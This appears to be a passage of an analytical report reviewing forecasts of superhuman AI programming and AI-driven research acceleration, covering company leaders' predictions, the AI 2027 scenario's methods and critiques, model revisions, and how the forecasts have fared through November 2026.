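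Another objection concerns the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more computing power, since their new ideas would otherwise have to wait to be tested. Counting that extra compute separately, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can give experiments more computing power without changing what it spends on training its final models.

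If experiment compute had been twice the old trend, the 6.0x uplift in the table would fall to 3.0x. Whether to credit AI with the extra compute is partly a matter of definition, because the company might not have bought it without faster researchers. It would help if AI companies published how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to report these figures, along with the share of research that AI performs, and to let outside evaluators check them.

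## Forecasts of superhuman programming and how they have fared

Since early 2025, several people have predicted dates for superhuman programming, and some of those dates have passed. Company leaders made the simplest predictions, each with one measure and one deadline. The AI Futures Project made the most detailed ones, and its forecasters have moved their dates later, then earlier again.

### Predictions by company leaders

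In February 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that an internal model ranked about 50th in the world at competitive programming and that OpenAI might reach first place by the end of the year. That September, OpenAI's system outscored every university team at the ICPC finals. But people finished ahead of OpenAI at the IOI and, as Understanding AI reported, in AtCoder's heuristic final.

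OpenAI won both AtCoder divisions in July 2026. Altman's predicted date was about seven months too early if the standard is the strongest individual programmers. That is a small error, but he could see results from unreleased models, which most forecasters can't.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a bolder forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and said that in twelve months we might be in one "where AI is writing essentially all of the code" (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He said programmers would still have to decide what to build, settle the overall design and judge whether it was secure.

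The first deadline passed in September 2025. A few months later, Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the 90% prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). His original claim was not limited to these companies, where one would expect the share of AI-written code to be highest. He gave no figure for code in general, so the prediction remains unsupported as a claim about all code.

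The second deadline was March 2026. In the interview shortly before then, Amodei described writing 100% of code as a further stage and did not say that anyone had reached it.

He also called the share of lines a very weak criterion. In his account, AI would next do 90% and then 100% of a software engineer's present tasks, including testing features and setting up computers, and only later would demand for engineers fall by 90%. Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into machine instructions, already write all the software that computers run, but nobody takes that as a measure of how much faster programmers work.

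Amodei's newer forecast is closer to what people mean by superhuman programming. He expected AI to do coding from start to finish in one or two years, between early 2027 and early 2028. He was less sure about work that a computer can't check, such as writing a novel, but said that skills from checkable tasks were already carrying over to it. Patel doubted that this was enough for software engineering, which includes writing memos about a product's direction. Amodei replied that such memos are the company's job, not the engineer's. People who define the engineer's job differently may disagree in 2028 about whether he was right.

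### How AI 2027 arrived at its dates

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, has a superhuman coder arriving in early 2027. The scenario's dates were not median forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but his median had slipped to 2028 by publication, and other team members had later medians. The post suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning about four in five possible futures would be slower.

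Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the date in two ways. One extends METR's time-horizon trend. The best model METR had tested could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, on tasks like METR's. That is 80,000 times as long, or 16.3 doublings, which would take 73 months at his median of 4.5 months per doubling. He added four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release. Counted from March 2025, the total gives a date of mid-2031.

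Two further assumptions bring the date forward. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. In the model, AI also speeds up AI research well before it can replace programmers. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's middle values with the research speedup give September 2028 if doublings take a constant time, and January 2027 if they get faster. The research speedup alone brings the date forward by almost three years.

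Estimates of the required time horizon were mostly guesswork. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half, which would take about six fewer doublings to reach than Lifland's median.

The other method starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the set of AI engineering tasks. A fitted curve put that date in 2026. The method then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and the real job. The table gives each forecaster's median for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated the gaps.

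| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| An AI company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch expected AI to master month-long tasks sooner than Lifland did, but its total is longer because it expected more trouble with large codebases, vague instructions and unforeseen problems, areas with little data to extrapolate from.

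These were the resulting medians for the superhuman coder, with 80% ranges:

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmark and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall judgement | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's overall median was later than both of his models because he expected them to contain mistakes. They did.

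### Objections to the curves

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym went through the forecast's code and published a long critique. The main target was the curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in December 2028 whatever horizon it starts from, so the forecast date hardly depends on how capable AI is now. Someone tested this by running the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and it still gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder within a few years. The lower start adds 36 doublings to Lifland's 16.3, but these take only eight more months.

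The critic also objected that the 10% was given without a range, although few inputs affected the result more. The assumed research speedup also looked wrong. When run backwards, the simulation implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the gain from AI tools was 3 to 30% for algorithms alone. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model, as Lifland later agreed.

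The forecasters' best argument for accelerating growth is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit on its horizon, so growth must eventually exceed any steady exponential. This may be true, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts, and a forecast for 2027 depends on it starting soon.

Results since then don't settle whether doubling times are constant or shrinking. Five doublings should take 22.5 months at a constant 4.5 months each and 18.4 months on the faster curve. METR's best horizon rose by about five doublings in the 20 months to November 2026, roughly halfway between the two, and METR changed its tasks during that period. The curves separate clearly only later, with ten doublings taking 45 months at the constant rate and 29 months on the faster curve.

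Lifland had already revised the models in May 2025 in response to feedback, which moved his medians to 2029 for the time-horizon method and 2030 for the gaps method. In December Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug as well. Suppose AI now makes research 1.1 times as fast and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The model needed a value for the halfway point, and the forecasters meant to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5:

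1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

The code interpolated the whole multiplier:

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

It therefore gave half-finished AI far too much credit for speeding up research, and this made the median about nine months too early.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with one model. It still extended METR's trend to the horizon that an Automated Coder might need, but it also simulated the computing power, staff and AI help behind the trend. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. With Lifland's median inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031:

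| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less speedup from AI before coding is automated | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power too | about 1 year |

The largest item includes the bug and a conceptual mistake. In the old model, AI that doubled research effort would double the pace of software progress for as long as it was in use. But easy discoveries run out, so the same doubling produces a smaller gain each year. Most of the five-year shift came from correcting the model rather than from new evidence about AI, which supports the critic's broader complaint that the original forecast depended heavily on modeling choices.

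The new model was also sensitive to the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo found that replacing his accelerating trend with a steady exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also used the doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the predicted date was 2030.

Three months later, in April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR's revised tasks and newer models had shown faster growth. He also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This time the revisions came mostly from new evidence, though the second change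 was a personal judgement about one model.

### Extrapolating uplift

Nobody knows which time horizon would make an AI company prefer its agents to its programmers, so in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a forecast based on coding uplift at AI companies.

The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI. The time to reach a target is

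doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's medians were a 2x uplift in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and a 20x uplift for an Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus one, must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

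| Inputs | Doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 32x needed | 5.0 | September 2028 |

All these dates are within 20 months of each other, so the method tolerates fairly large errors in a single input. It doesn't protect against the trend ending, for instance if agents speed up everything except design decisions and then stall.

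The evidence for the doubling time is thin. In surveys, Anthropic staff put their coding uplift at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. The gain above 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the newest model was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Staff can misjudge their own speed, and an error that grows over time would distort the trend. If the first estimate was accurate and the second was double the true figure, the gain doubled only twice in those seven months.

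A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be, because the same person chose the inputs each time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

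These were the three authors' overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as the technology allows:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is earlier than May 2028 partly because growth in uplift accelerates in the full model as automation nears completion. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, as he had in 2025, and because AI companies might run short of good training data. Halstead thought progress might come to depend on agents' judgement and trustworthiness, which could improve more slowly than their technical skill. The three medians differ by about two years, and the upper ends of the ranges differ by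 40 years.

### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published the next revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), only twelve weeks later. All of them now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

Unlike the Automated Coder, a superhuman AI researcher has to choose experiments as well as program them. Because it must also qualify as an Automated Coder, the update implies that coding would be fully automated by the same date or earlier. Kokotajlo previously gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

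The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. That was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
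| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift per point on Epoch AI's benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method runs the AI Futures Model many times with different inputs and keeps only the runs in which AI's speedup in November 2026 was about 1.7x. It gives the earliest date because it also simulates how automation would speed up later progress. The other methods in the table leave this feedback out, and for that reason their dates may be too late. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2x in May, this method's date moved later.

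The August model gave a very low probability to a speedup of 1.7x or more by November. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave it less than a 4% chance. A result that surprising could mean that either the model or the measurement was badly wrong. If METR would report such a speedup 60% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it was not, its report would raise a prior probability of 4% to only 20%. With a false alarm rate of 2%, the probability would rise to 56%. These numbers are made up, but they show how much the conclusion depends on METR's reliability, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence.

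Most of the methods also rely on data about Anthropic, much of it from the company itself, so their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent measurements would be. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusion.

Others who accepted METR's finding differed in how much they concluded from it. Cotra noted that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought much of the evidence had been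 available for months.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

In October 2025, Karpathy expected agents to need another decade, mainly because they could not keep learning on the job as an employee does and because each step up in reliability, such as from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo agreed that the inability to learn on the job was a plausible obstacle. But he doubted that AI research required such learning, since companies could retrain their models often and give agents very large stores of notes. The rapid progress of 2026 is evidence against useful agents taking a full decade. It is weaker evidence about the last steps in reliability, which matter most for replacing a company's programmers entirely.

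The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did, because organisations have to change how they work and make the systems dependable. Software releases have risen much less than the amount of code written, which fits their view. But their argument mostly concerns the wider economy. An AI company can adopt its own tools within days, so an Automated Coder could exist at one company while most programmers elsewhere worked much as before.

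Naam disputes the forecasts with records of work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the tasks that AI could do in the original AI 2027 scenario were 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's records and 114 times as long as those in Google's. Closing a 111-fold gap would take 6.8 doublings, or about two years at 3.6 months each. The delay would be longer if horizons at work also grow more slowly, as he found for OpenAI between June and October. Part of the gap may come from how the companies count human time and from tasks that nobody could do.

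Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI and Google, while the November update relies on Anthropic. Naam discusses the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead, in which case both could be right. He calls on Anthropic to publish the same kind of data, which would be the most direct way to find out.

Surveys give much later dates but are hard to interpret. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median forecasts were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Machines that were better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the questions through. Combined forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two public prediction sites, gave even odds of human-level general AI by 2030. Neither source asked specifically about programming, and both predate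 the results of 2026.

### The record so far

AI 2027 made enough numerical predictions for its authors to compare its pace with actual progress. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to 75%, and in August to a range of 70 to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

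The average covers some large differences:

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | A typical run of the model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% time horizon | The published graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| AI's speedup of software research | – | Behind, mostly because the starting estimate was too high |

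The time horizon grew on schedule if judged against the model, but a third too slowly if judged against the faulty graph that most readers saw. The overall figure also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they published the individual results, so others can recalculate the figure with different weights.

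Progress at 65 to 90% of the predicted pace is a good result for a scenario meant to be faster than four fifths of possible futures. This is better evidence about the scenario's estimate of the trend than about its central claim, that progress speeds up sharply once AI automates coding, because the scenario places that point after 2025.

Other forecasters also erred in both directions. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

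The forecasters' own medians have been less steady than the trends behind them:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028, intelligence explosion | 2030, superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | late 2029, Automated Coder | 2032, Automated Coder |
| April 2026 | mid-2028, Automated Coder | mid-2030, Automated Coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027, Automated Coder | January 2030, Automated Coder |
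| November 2026 | 2027, superhuman AI researcher | 2027, superhuman AI researcher |

Lifland's date moved by more than two years between August and November, and the November forecast was for a harder milestone. Over the same period, the forecasters' estimate of how much AI speeds up research went from well behind the AI 2027 scenario to five months ahead of it. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but these are similar enough that either AI's contribution jumped in the second half of 2026 or at least one estimate is badly wrong.
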